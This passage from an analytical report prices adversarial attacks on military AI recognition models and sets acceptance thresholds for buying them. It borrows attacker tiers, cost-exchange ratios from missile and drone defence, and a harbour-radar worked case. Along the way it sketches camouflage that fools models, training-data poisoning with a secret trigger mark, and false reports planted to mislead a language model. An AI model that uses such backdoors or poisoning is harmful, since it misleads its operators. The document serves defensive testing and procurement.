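At the time, ready-made tools for the simplest attacks cost between $40 and $4,000, while states in the top two tiers could invest billions. Those billions pay for a standing capability, whereas RAND's $1 billion is for a single operation, so a buyer shouldn't treat them as the same kind of budget.

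The Board's example of a top-tier attack is an operation in which Soviet intelligence got altered parts into 16 IBM typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad between 1976 and 1984. The parts transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers had to work six days a week, using X-rays, to find the alteration.

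This scale was meant for computer networks, but it applies fairly well to AI models if one ignores the money. A low-tier attacker copies a published pattern for hiding trucks, and a middle-tier attacker designs a new one. A top-tier attacker might tamper with the training data so that the model ignores any vehicle with a certain mark on its roof. During acceptance testing, testers can try patterns of the first two kinds on the finished model, but they are unlikely to guess the secret mark, so the buyer has to check the supplier and the data to address that threat.

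The Board thought that good defences could stop attackers in tiers I and II, but that nobody could fully defend against tiers V and VI, so the United States would also have to deter those attackers. If that is true of AI models, a buyer who requires a model to withstand attacks by a top-tier state may be asking for something no model can do.

Strong attackers sometimes use cheap methods, though. The Board expected them to try simple attacks first, partly to avoid exposing their best ones. Even a state with a large budget will probably hide a truck under a $900 roof if that works.

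### What a budget leaves out

What an attacker can do depends on skills and access as well as money. A militia with $1 million may not find an engineer who understands military recognition models and will work for it, but a technician at the drone's manufacturer may be able to copy the model for nothing. RAND puts insiders like this in OC3, alongside criminal groups with $1 million, because defending against them takes a similar investment. An attacker who can get near the equipment may also need little money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

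An established attacker also pays less than a newcomer for the same attack. According to RAND, analysts often judge a system's security by the full price of breaking it, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way into the Chrome browser. A state that already has the staff and tools pays much less for each further operation. Suppose an attack on a recognition model costs $5 million from scratch, including $4 million for a laboratory, test drones and training. A state that already has these pays only $1 million. Its budget is 1,000 times the militia's, but it can buy 5,000 times as many attacks because it pays a fifth of the price for each.

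A state has to divide its money and people among many targets. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Suppose a state has $100 million for attacks on the buyer's army and is considering four targets.

| Target | Attack cost | Expected gain | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | $60 million | $300 million | $5 |
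| Depot software | $10 million | $40 million | $4 |
| Radio network | $30 million | $90 million | $3 |
| Recognition model | $10 million | $20 million | $2 |

The first three attacks use up the money, so the state leaves the model alone, even though attacking it would bring in twice what it cost. The model fails the break-even condition but is safe for now. If the army improves its radar enough that the state gives up on attacking the radar, that frees $60 million, and the model is the next target on the state's list. The buyer can't see that list, so it would be risky to accept a weak model on the assumption that the enemy has better targets.

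### Finished attacks in weaker hands

A state can also give its attack to a friendly group. States already arm such groups, as Iran has armed the Houthis in Yemen with drones and missiles, and a computer file containing a camouflage pattern is much easier to deliver.

In the earlier example, the pattern for hiding trucks cost $2 million to develop and $500 per truck to apply. The small group, with its $50,000, could never have developed the pattern, but if a sponsor supplies the design, the group can disguise 100 trucks. For an adversary with a sponsor, the buyer should therefore leave the fixed cost F out of C and require

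nc > min(V, B)

Disguising a convoy of 20 trucks costs $10,000, well below the small group's spending limit of $50,000. The small group is the weakest of the three adversaries, so the model fails even if the buyer has left the state out of scope.

Sponsors can hand over some attacks more easily than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish stolen weights, which a thief can use at once, from a stolen technique, which is valuable only to someone with the computing, data and engineers to apply it. A finished camouflage pattern is like the weights, since a militia needs only boards and paint to use it. The method for designing new patterns is more like the technique. If the army retrains its model so that the pattern stops working, the militia has to go back to its sponsor for another. Frequent retraining may therefore protect an army better against sponsored groups than against their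 sponsors.

The sponsor also has a reason to keep a good attack to itself, because each new user makes discovery more likely. Suppose the pattern would be worth $20 million to the state in a future war if it still worked. Sharing it raises the chance that the army will discover it before then from 10% to 30%. Sharing then costs the state an average of $4 million, so it will share only if the militia's success is worth more than that. Passing on an attack that the state has already used openly costs it almost nothing, so a buyer worried about militias should at least test the model against attacks that states have already used.

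Non-state groups can also help states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who can't use a technique may sell it to someone who can. A militia that shoots down a drone could likewise sell the recognition model to a state, which could then mount a white-box attack without paying for spies.

### Lindsay's case that the strong benefit

Researchers disagree about whether computer attacks mainly help the weak or the strong. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) describes a "Cyber Revolution" thesis that the internet favours militarily weaker actors. Lindsay argues that the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges supports the opposite view, because the attack was so complex that it took powerful states to carry it out. In Lindsay's view, the ability to carry out such attacks slightly increases the advantage of the strong over the weak.

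Lindsay and Kello debated this point in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014). Lindsay noted that the reported price of $300 million, consistent with Slayton's estimate, did not include the infrastructure and experience that American and Israeli agencies already had. A newcomer would have had to pay for those too. Iran had also neglected simple precautions, leaving default passwords in place and known flaws unpatched, but the attackers still needed years of planning and reconnaissance.

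Kello replied that non-state actors can do alarming harm without matching a state's abilities, and may start a crisis that governments cannot control. During the 2007 attacks on Estonia's websites, Estonian officials considered invoking NATO's collective defence clause. Kello expected cyberattacks to have more effect on which players matter than on the balance of power between states.

In the article that Lindsay criticised, Kello had already accepted that the high cost of a high-impact operation limits what weak states and non-state groups can gain, but he denied that this gives defenders the advantage. Harvard's Belfer Center published a version of the article.

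Lindsay is more convincing than Kello about precise sabotage, although one case is weak evidence for a general rule. Kello is more convincing about crude disruption, which Estonia's attackers could carry out with rented computers. Attacks on AI models include both kinds. The choice of adversary hardly matters if a cheap roof is enough to fool the model, because all three adversaries can afford one. But if the only way to fool the model is to tamper with it at the factory, leaving states out of scope excludes most of the threat.

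### What AI agents change

Lindsay's argument depends on skilled work being scarce and expensive, but AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, are making some of it much cheaper. Code-breaking is a recent example. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Researchers measure progress in factoring against a public list of challenge numbers.

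In 2020, the record for factoring an RSA number rose to 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that this took tens of thousands of machines a few months, or about 2,700 years of work for a single processor core. The record stood for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 using the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors (GPUs) and ran it on idle machines.

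In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that agents working with cryptographers had found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them.

The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the September records as faster engineering, not a mathematical break. The agents did work that would otherwise have needed expert programmers, but somebody still had to supply the computers. By one estimate, a recent factorisation took 4,900 GPU-days, or about $400,000 at market prices. The militia could afford that, but the small group could not. Weis thinks 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of GPUs. These organisations far outnumber the world's leading intelligence agencies, but few insurgent groups are among them.

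Factoring also suits AI agents unusually well. An agent can work on the problem in private without a time limit, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the two factors, which *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints in full. An enemy designing a pattern for trucks gets this kind of feedback only when testing it on a stand-in model on a computer. Testing the pattern outdoors still takes a drone, a truck and good weather.

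The earlier price list for the truck pattern shows roughly how much difference this makes. Skilled time accounted for $900,000 of the $2 million fixed cost. If AI agents cut that by 90%, the fixed cost falls to $1.19 million, still more than the militia's $1 million. If they also halve the cost of data and intelligence, the total falls to $815,000, which leaves the militia enough to disguise 370 trucks. The militia may benefit even more from having the skills at all, since it might not have been able to hire engineers at any price.

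A general fall in attack costs would affect RAND's levels unevenly, because the spending limit rises tenfold between some levels and a hundredfold between others. If every attack became ten times cheaper, one that now costs $8 million and requires an OC4 budget would cost $800,000, which an OC3 attacker could afford. An attack that now costs $800,000 would cost $80,000, which is still too much for the lone professional in OC2.

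The levels also depend on what a given team can do, and this is changing too. RAND defines OC3 partly as the work of ten experienced professionals over several months. If one person with AI agents can do the same work, that person belongs in OC3 even with only $10,000 to spend. A buyer who assigned adversaries to levels in 2024 should therefore check whether those assignments are still correct.

RSA users can protect themselves by choosing longer keys. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as the 896-bit record, so the key would be safe even if attacks became a thousand times cheaper. Nobody can give a recognition model a margin that large. A model that costs $3 million to break has a threefold margin against a militia with $1 million, so a tenfold fall in attack costs would put breaking it within the militia's budget. This is a good reason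 to set a retest date when accepting a model.

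## Using cost-exchange ratios from missile and drone defence

Retesting a model is useful only if the army can afford to fix what the test finds, and to keep fixing it as the enemy invents new attacks. Military planners study long contests like this with the cost-exchange ratio. With the defender on top, it is

defender's cost of cancelling the attack / attacker's cost of making it

A ratio of 5 then means five defensive dollars for every offensive dollar.

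The ratio can favour the army even when the break-even condition favours attacking, and vice versa. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and gains the enemy $3 million, and the army can repair its model for $100,000. The ratio is 0.1, which is very good for the army, but the enemy still attacks because it gains three times what it spends. If the attack gains only $500,000 and the repair costs $5 million, the ratio is 5, which is bad for the army, but a sensible enemy never attacks because it would lose money. The ratio is more useful for judging which side will run out of money first if both carry on, though that also depends on their budgets. A defender with ten times the attacker's budget can afford a ratio of up to 10.

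### Nike-X and the last move

The ratio became important in the 1960s, when the US Army was designing Nike-X, a system of radars and fast short-range missiles called Sprints, to protect American cities from Soviet nuclear missiles. The Army assumed that the Soviets would aim two warheads at each target and send nine decoys with each warhead. The radars would detect 20 objects per target, and the Army would fire two Sprints at each object, or 40 in total. Given the prices of the missiles, the Army thought this was good value.

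Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, pointed out that the Soviets had the last move. Once the United States had built its defences, the Soviets could aim at undefended cities or send enough warheads to overwhelm the defended ones, without buying more missiles. The Americans would not know which they had chosen. An enemy who captures a drone and studies its recognition model also has the last move, because the army has already decided what to train the model against.

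In 1964 Kent estimated that limiting American casualties to 30% of the population would take two dollars of defensive spending for every dollar the Soviet Union spent on offence, and that limiting them to 10% would take six. He then found that he had used an outdated exchange rate for the rouble, and correcting it raised the ratio for 30% from 2 to 20. Another account of the study gives a corrected ratio of only 6, but in both accounts the defence had to spend more than the attacker. According to Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the study's main conclusion was that offensive systems dominated the US–Soviet balance. The Army's original plan for Nike-X ended in 1967, and the argument about ratios helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

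A buyer of AI models could easily repeat the mistake with the rouble by using wages in the buyer's own country to estimate what the enemy's engineers cost. In these figures, the ratio also depends heavily on how much protection is required. A model that has to find 99% of disguised launchers will probably have a much worse ratio than one that has to find 70%.

Decoys were one reason attacking was so cheap. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *Theater Missile Defense, National ABM Systems, and the Future of Deterrence*, describes putting a warhead inside a balloon and releasing empty balloons beside it, so that the defender has to destroy them all or work out which one holds the warhead. The attacker can also vary the appearance of the real warheads, which makes them easier to imitate. Similarly, if an army disguises some of its missile launchers as fuel tankers and others as bread lorries, every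 real tanker and bread lorry becomes a free decoy.

Garwin measures the ratio by what the attacker must pay to do a similar amount of damage again, rather than exactly the same damage. This is sensible for AI models too, because after a repair the enemy may only need to hide enough trucks from some sensor, rather than the same trucks from the same drone.

### Nitze's test and Costlow's objections

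In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, made the ratio a test for deploying missile defences. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was funding research into new defences, and Nitze announced that the government would deploy them only if they worked, could survive an attack, and were "cost effective at the margin". The last condition meant that adding defence had to be cheap enough that the Soviets would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it.

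"At the margin" means that the ratio compares the cost of the next improvement with the cost of the enemy's response to it. It excludes the billions already spent on a radar and the cost of developing a recognition model.

The rule also had a political purpose. In Arms Control Wonk's *Nitze’s Strategic Concept* (2010), Michael Krepon explains that Nitze and the secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to prioritise deep cuts in nuclear weapons over missile defence. The ambitious defences that their opponents favoured could not satisfy the rule, but the rule sounded too reasonable to argue against.

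Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, does attack it, or at least its use as a veto. He finds four unstated assumptions behind it:

- the adversary knows the true ratio;
- it wants to spend what it would take to beat the defence;
- it can spend that much;
- it doesn't already believe it can beat the defence.

The assumptions about wanting to spend and being able to spend are close to the two halves of the break-even condition. Costlow is right that using the ratio means assuming both. If a militia has $1 million and its next attack on a model would cost $3 million, it can't afford the attack, even if the army's next repair would cost $10 million.

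Costlow also complains that critics apply the rule only to missile defence. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and a weapon that could sink it would surely cost far less, but nobody cancels carriers for that reason alone. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads, nobody would regret using them because they cost more than the warheads. He would first decide how much the country values an objective and then decide what it should pay to achieve it.

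His examples apply best to an enemy that cannot keep adding weapons. North Korea might have ten warheads to send, but the Soviet Union could have built another thousand, and with a poor ratio the defence would then have stopped protecting anyone. The comparison with a carrier is still useful for AI models. A carrier has uses besides surviving missiles, and a recognition model that misses disguised trucks still finds the undisguised ones. A poor ratio is therefore not enough to reject the model, but it is a good reason not to plan on winning a long contest in which the enemy keeps changing its disguises and the model's owner keeps repairing the model.

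### What it costs to stop a drone

The war in Ukraine has provided more recent prices. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes*, from a research institute in Washington, covers more than 14,700 attack drones that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024. Most were Shaheds, slow propeller-driven drones of Iranian design. Estimates of their price ran from $20,000 to $80,000, and the researchers settled on $35,000. Fewer than one in ten hit its target, so Russia paid about

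$35,000 / 0.1 = $350,000

for each target struck. The best Russian missile by this measure, the Kh-22, cost around $1 million per target struck. But a Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds and a Shahed 110, so a pound delivered by Shahed cost about seven times as much. The cheapest weapon depends on whether one counts targets or pounds. Counting deceptions has the same weakness, because it treats a hidden bread lorry and a hidden missile launcher as equals.

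The table compares the price of a Shahed drone with the prices of two Western interceptors, using rounded figures and assuming that no interceptor misses. Both ratios show how many dollars the defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends.

| Interceptor | Price | Fired at every drone | Fired only at drones that would hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-9X, used by the NASAMS system | $1 million | 29 | 2.9 |
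| PAC-3, used by the Patriot system | $3 million | 86 | 8.6 |

The last column is ten times better for the defender because Russia has to launch about ten drones to get one through. If machine guns and jamming stop the other nine, an expensive missile fired at the tenth cancels $350,000 of Russian spending instead of $35,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of the guns and jamming, and it assumes the defenders can tell which drone will get through. In a similar comparison, CSIS finds that each AIM-9X fired at a drone loses more than $600,000 in value. CSIS does not calculate a true cost-exchange ratio, because the data don't show how Ukraine stopped each drone or which "drones" were cheap decoys.

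### The value of what the interceptor protects

Critics often say that such ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, by Wes Rumbaugh, considers the US Navy's battles with the Houthis in the Red Sea, where reporters noticed ships firing $2 million missiles at $2,000 drones, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But when the destroyer USS *Gravely* used a cheap gun against an anti-ship missile, the missile came within a mile of the ship before the gun destroyed it. The cheaper shot saved the Navy money but risked a ship worth roughly $2 billion and everyone on board.

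If an incoming missile would destroy the ship, a $2 million interceptor is worth firing when it lowers the chance of a hit by more than

$2 million / $2 billion = 0.1%

A small drone would do less damage. If a hit would cost $50 million, a $2 million interceptor is worth firing only if it lowers the chance of a hit by more than 4 percentage points. A buyer can judge the price of a better AI model in the same way.

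But a defender can run out of interceptors as well as money. Suppose a ship carries 60 long-range interceptors. Sixty drones costing $120,000 in total can use them all up, and the next attack may be a missile that only a long-range interceptor could have stopped. Firing an interceptor at a drone therefore means giving up whatever it could have protected later, which may be worth much more than the interceptor's $2 million price.

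Production can be the tighter limit. According to CSIS, US factories were making 137 AIM-9X and 48 PAC-3 missiles a month, while Russia launched more than 1,800 drones a month in the last four months of 2024. That output would have given Ukraine about one missile for each drone that got through, if Ukraine had received all of it, used it for nothing else and never missed. Rumbaugh accepts that the United States cannot intercept every Houthi missile indefinitely. He sees air defence as a way to gain time to end the threat by other means.

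### The argument over the Iran war

The debate returned in 2026 with the American war against Iran. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, compared American air defence to "throwing Ferraris at Frisbees". Robert Greenway, a former White House official, replied in The Washington Times (2026) that the price of an interceptor should be weighed against the lives and property it saves. He cited the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, a base in Jordan, where a single drone killed three American soldiers. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by the US Army officer Peter Mitchell, makes the same argument using the threat of ballistic missiles, which cheap weapons cannot stop.

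Greenway and Mitchell both want large numbers of cheap interceptors for cheap drones, and Mitchell calls using a PAC-3 against a $500 drone unsustainable. Greenway mentions a guided rocket that costs less than $35,000, which would bring the ratio against a Shahed down to about 1. They disagree mostly about whether a bad ratio against drones is a reason to buy fewer of the expensive interceptors. Mitchell's case that it isn't is persuasive, because an army without them has nothing to fire at a ballistic missile.

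But the critics were right that the pace could not last. War on the Rocks reports that the defenders used up their best interceptors at rates that would have been hard to sustain in a longer campaign, and that the cost exchange favoured Iran until American and allied strikes reduced the number of incoming weapons. A defender with a poor ratio can sometimes improve it by attacking the source of the weapons. This may not work against a camouflage pattern, because destroying the workshop does not destroy the copies.

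### Russia's costlier drones

Ukraine found a cheap defence against Russia's Shahed drones. According to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no antidote to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026), small electric interceptor drones, guided by a network of sensors, had made the original model ineffective. Russia responded by fitting jet engines. The first jet version flew at 300 to 350 km/h, about twice as fast as the original, and the new models cost several times as much to build.

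The higher price may still have been worth paying. If Ukraine's interceptors had cut the share of Shaheds getting through from 10% to 3%, Russia would have paid almost $1.2 million for each $35,000 drone that got through. Going by President Zelenskyy's figures in Zoria (2026), *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*, 45% of the jet drones were getting through. If a jet drone costs five times as much as a Shahed, or $175,000, each one that gets through costs about $390,000, a third as much. An attacker whose cheap attack is failing may therefore do better to pay more per attempt. For example, an enemy might replace painted boards with a disguise that also fools a thermal camera.

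The defender's cost depends on which weapon can shoot the drone down. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save*, reports that shooting down one jet drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million. If the drone costs $175,000, the defender spends between about $0.01 and $23 for each dollar the attacker spends. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that jet drones threaten the low-cost layer that keeps Ukraine's air defence affordable, rather than its missile defence. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, cites a Ukrainian lawmaker who says the newest version may reach 1,000 km/h and that stopping the fastest drones requires missiles as well as interceptor drones.

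The new contest is expensive for both sides. Zelenskyy says captured documents show Russia planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. A cost-exchange ratio measured in 2024 would have been badly out of date by then, because the costs of both attack and defence had changed.

### What it costs to repair a model

With AI models, the equivalent of a target struck is a successful deception, such as a truck that a drone flies over without marking. The equivalent of an interceptor is a repair, which requires the army to detect that something is wrong, retrain and retest the model, and load it onto the drones again. The prices below are invented, like the earlier ones for the truck pattern.

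| Step | What the army pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | checking a sample of flights against other sources | $300,000 |
| Retraining | photographs of disguised trucks, labels and computing | $200,000 |
| Retesting | trials against the new pattern, old patterns and ordinary scenes | $400,000 |
| Redeploying | loading the new model onto 500 drones | $100,000 |
| Total | | $1,000,000 |

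After the repair, the enemy needs a new pattern. Suppose the second design costs $400,000 instead of $2 million, because the enemy already has the engineers, photographs and stand-in models from the first attempt. Applying the new pattern still costs $500 per truck, and the pattern fools the model 60% of the time until the army repairs the model again.

| Trucks | Enemy's cost | Enemy's cost per deception | Army's repair cost per deception | Defensive dollars per offensive dollar |
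|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $450,000 | $7,500 | $16,667 | 2.2 |
| 1,200 | $1 million | $1,389 | $1,389 | 1 |
| 10,000 | $5.4 million | $900 | $167 | 0.19 |

The army does badly against a small force and well against a large one, the reverse of missile defence. An interceptor destroys one missile, so an attacker who doubles the number of missiles roughly doubles the defender's bill. Repairing the model works against every copy of the pattern at once, and the army can copy the new model onto another drone for almost nothing. The enemy can also copy the design for nothing, but it still has to pay to repaint its trucks.

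This advantage disappears when the attack is also digital. Suppose the army uses a language model to rank intelligence reports, and the enemy plants false reports that push a real warning down the list. If the army spends $1 million retraining the model to fix this, the enemy might reword the reports for $1,000. The army would then be spending 1,000 times as much as the enemy, a ratio as bad as that of firing Navy missiles at Houthi drones. It would do better to look for a cheaper defence, such as checking where each report came from, than to retrain the model after every new wording.

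The table also assumes that a repair works completely. If it only cuts the success rate from 60% to 30%, the army pays twice as much for each deception it prevents, and the enemy may not bother with a new pattern.

Training a model to withstand attacks in general costs more than training it to withstand one known pattern. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) explains that adversarial training creates new attacks on the training data in every round. If the attack program takes ten steps, and each step needs about as much computing as an ordinary round, the training needs about eleven times as much computing. In the example, this might raise the cost of computing from $50,000 to $550,000 and the cost of the whole repair by half.

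### The speed of repair

Vivdych says the jet drones are turning the war into a contest over reaction time. The contest between attackers and defenders of AI models will probably also depend on reaction time, because a disguise stays useful only until the drones receive the repaired model.

For the enemy with 1,200 trucks, a new pattern costs $1 million. If hiding the trucks is worth $50,000 a day, the pattern pays for itself after 20 days. If the army takes 30 days to repair the model, the enemy makes $500,000 on each pattern. If the army takes 10 days, the enemy loses $500,000. The cost-exchange ratio is 1 in both cases, because each side spends $1 million per round, but the attack fails the break-even condition when the repair takes 10 days.

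Speed also limits how often the enemy has a working attack. Let D be the number of days the army takes to repair the model, and E the number of days the enemy then takes to produce another pattern. The share of time during which the enemy can fool the model is

D / (D + E)

If the army takes 30 days to repair the model and the enemy takes 90 days to produce a new pattern, the share is 25%. If AI agents help the enemy produce a pattern in 30 days, the share rises to 50%, and the army has to repair the model in 10 days to bring it back to 25%.

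A careful enemy would prepare the next pattern before the army had dealt with the last one. E is then zero, and the enemy can fool the model all the time until patterns or money run out. Faster repairs still make the enemy use up patterns faster. With 30-day repairs, the enemy needs about 12 patterns a year, at a cost of $12 million. With 10-day repairs it needs about 36, at $36 million, and the army spends the same on repairs. The ratio matters most here, because the side that can afford fewer rounds will have to stop first.

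A larger budget may not let the army repair its model fast enough. Just as a missile defence can run short of interceptors, the army can run short of people and places to test a model. If one test team with one range needs 45 days to check a repaired model, it can approve about eight repairs a year, however large the budget. The army could skip some tests, but a hurried repair may bring back an old weakness or make the model worse at finding ordinary trucks.

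Keeping a spare model ready might save time, since the army could switch to it as soon as it noticed the disguise. The spare would have to differ a good deal from the original, because a pattern that fools one model may well fool its replacement. In RAND's image test, alterations designed on a substitute model had most of the effect of those designed on the real one.

### Comparing training time with attack time

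Meyers and colleagues turned the comparison of attack time and training time into a score that anyone can calculate:

training time per image / average time to find an attack on one image

The score is the defender's training time per image divided by the time an attack program needs to find an alteration that works, so a high score is bad for the defender. For example, a model that takes ten hours to train on 50,000 images takes 0.72 seconds per image. If the attack program needs 0.1 seconds, the score is 7.2. Meyers and colleagues regard a model with a score well above 1 as broken.

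To estimate the attack time, they used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to predict how long patients will live, to predict how long a model will withstand an attack of a given strength. They tested several sizes of ResNet, a popular image-recognition network, on three public collections of small pictures, in combination with six attacks and four defences, such as adding random noise to the training pictures or rejecting low-confidence answers.

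None of the defences was consistently better than having no defence. For most attacks, even the best configurations failed on about 75% of the pictures. Larger networks lasted slightly longer, but mainly because they took longer to process each picture, which slowed the attack program. They also took much longer to train, so the smallest network tended to get the best score. Every configuration did very badly against two standard white-box attacks.

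The result is strong evidence that making this kind of network bigger is a poor way to protect it. It is a much weaker estimate of a military cost-exchange ratio, because the score measures only computing time and assumes that both sides use similar hardware. In the earlier price list for the truck pattern, computing was 2.5% of the fixed cost, and it would also be a small part of the cost of an ordinary repair. With 1,200 trucks, both sides spend about $1 million a round, even if the attack program runs in seconds.

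A slow model can also get a good score without being any harder to fool. If a developer made the model wait a second before each answer, the attack would take longer and the score would improve, but an attacker with a copy of the model would remove the delay.

The score also conflicts with Nitze's phrase "at the margin". Its numerator is the cost of training the whole model, which the army has already paid. The army needs to know the cost of the next repair, which may be much less if it can retrain the existing model on a few thousand new pictures. Counting the original training is close to judging an aircraft carrier a bad investment because a missile costs less than the ship.

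Meyers and colleagues left out adversarial training because it takes so long to run. They calculate that a defence that worked 99% of the time would improve the score about a hundredfold. That might be enough to pass, but they consider 99% optimistic.

The defender can also improve the ratio by slowing the attacker's work. *Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) adds a stage that cleans up each picture before the model classifies it, to increase the time an attacker needs to defeat the combination. This would help most against attacks whose cost is almost entirely computing. Ten times as much computing for the truck pattern would raise the computing cost from $50,000 to $500,000, but the total fixed cost only from $2 million to $2.45 million. The cleaning stage also takes time on every picture, which could be a problem on a small drone.

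The defender can also buy faster computers. *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues, 2024) found that newer, more powerful hardware shortened training, but the extra cost in money and electricity far outpaced the small gains in accuracy. An army in a hurry might still pay for faster hardware, since saving a few days on a repair can be worth more than the computing costs.

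## Setting the acceptance threshold and testing against it

Testers can't measure what an attack would be worth to an enemy, and they rarely have an enemy's time or money. The buyer therefore has to turn the break-even condition into a result that testers can check, such as "ten engineers with a copy of the model and a year to work must not get more than one boat in a hundred past the radar". This takes five steps:

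1. Write down the mission and the adversaries in scope before anyone tests the model.
2. Estimate each adversary's expected gain and budget as ranges.
3. Take the high estimate of each and find the smaller of the two. The low estimate of the attack cost has to exceed it.
4. Turn this requirement into conditions for the red team: what the testers know, how long they have, what they can spend and which methods they may use.
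5. Set a date for the next test, and list the events that would bring it forward.

The mission description has to cover what happens after an error, because the enemy's gain depends on it. "Finding vehicles" is too vague to estimate that gain, so the description should be as specific as "reporting missile launchers in daylight to an artillery unit that fires within ten minutes".

Using ranges can save the analysts some work. Suppose they think a militia would gain between $3 million and $10 million from an attack and has between $400,000 and $1 million to spend. The limit is then $1 million, the most the militia could spend, and they don't need to settle the gain because even their lowest estimate of it is higher. If they estimate that breaking the model costs between $800,000 and $4 million, the model fails because the low end is under the limit, even though the middle of the range is more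 than twice as high as the limit.

The low estimate of the attack cost has to come from itemizing the cheapest known route and pricing each item at the low end of its range. If the red team finds a cheaper attack, that lowers the estimate, but a failed red-team attempt doesn't justify raising it.

### A worked case

Suppose a navy guards a harbour with radar, and an AI model sorts the small boats the radar detects into fishing boats and suspicious ones. An enemy smuggling weapons fits its boats with metal reflectors, arranged so that the model classifies the boats as fishing boats. If the trick fails, the boat turns back. The figures that follow are invented. Developing the arrangement costs $400,000 and each trip costs $5,000. A quarter of the trips succeed, each success is worth $2 million to the enemy, and the enemy makes 20 trips before the navy repairs the model.

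The expected gain is

20 × 0.25 × $2 million = $10 million

and the attack cost is

$400,000 + 20 × $5,000 = $500,000

The attack brings in 20 times what it costs, so the model fails against any enemy that can afford it. The table shows how much the navy would have to change each number, while holding the others fixed, to make the attack lose money.

| Quantity | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $400,000 | more than $9.9 million |
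| Cost per trip | $5,000 | more than $480,000 |
| Success rate | 25% | less than 1.25% |
| Trips before repair | 20 | impossible |

Faster repair can't stop the attack alone because even a single trip pays. It costs $405,000, including development, and brings in $500,000 on average.

Two smaller changes together do better. If a new model cuts the success rate to 5%, and the navy repairs it after four trips, the enemy gains $400,000 and spends $420,000, for a loss of $20,000. The lower success rate also makes the early repair easier, because when most of the boats fail, the navy has more chances to see the reflectors and work out what they are for.

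A loss of $20,000 is too small to rely on, though, because one more trip before the repair would turn it into a $75,000 profit for the enemy. The next table therefore assumes that the navy's estimates may be wrong by a factor of two, always in the enemy's favour.

| Quantity | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost per trip | $5,000 | $2,500 |
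| Gain per success | $2 million | $4 million |
| Trips before repair | 4 | 8 |
| Success rate at which the attack breaks even | 5.25% | 0.69% |

The last row is the acceptance threshold. On the cautious estimates, it is between seven and eight times as strict.

A smuggling group with $250,000 can't afford to develop the attack if it costs $400,000, the best estimate. If it costs $200,000, the cautious estimate, the group can afford it and has enough left for 20 trips. The navy therefore can't rule the group out on budget alone unless it has good evidence for the higher figure.

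If a state gives the group a finished design, the development cost disappears. At a success rate of 5%, each trip then costs $5,000 and brings in $100,000 on average. The rate would have to fall below 0.25% before the group lost money, which is probably too much to ask of a model. But the navy could send a patrol to seize every boat that fails to fool the radar. If a boat and its cargo are worth $100,000 to the group, the break-even success rate is

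($5,000 + $100,000) / ($2 million + $100,000) = 5%

The patrol raises the acceptable success rate twentyfold without any change to the model.

### Conditions for the red team

The navy's red team needs different conditions for each adversary. For the harbour radar, they might look like this:

| Condition | Smuggling group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | published material and what one can see from the shore | the model, its training data and the radar's manual |
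| People and time | two engineers for four months | ten engineers for a year |
| Money, including wages | $250,000 | $1.5 million |
| Methods | anything a boat's crew could do, with any AI tool on sale | the same, plus tampering with the training data |

A real state could spend far more than $1.5 million. The navy makes up for some of this by giving the testers information that a state would have to steal. It should also adjust the testers' budget for local prices. If the group's engineers earn a third of what the testers earn, the testers need three times as much for wages to do the same amount of work.

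When a team has an arrangement of reflectors that it expects to work, the navy tries it at sea. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.69%, the navy needs about 435 trips without a success. At $2,000 a trip, accepting a good model costs $870,000, though a bad one costs little to reject because the trials can stop at the first success.

Faster repair makes the trials cheaper. If the navy can guarantee a repair after two trips, the cautious threshold rises from 0.69% to 2.6%, and the trials need only about 116 trips. This saves about $640,000, which the navy could spend on detecting attacks sooner.

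The rule is also hard on the supplier. A model with a true attack success rate of 0.3% is well within the cautious threshold, but it would get through 435 trips without a successful attack only about 27% of the time. Allowing one or two successes in a longer series would be fairer but cost more. The trips also have to cover different weather, boats and times of day, because 435 trips on one calm morning would mostly show how the radar works in those conditions.

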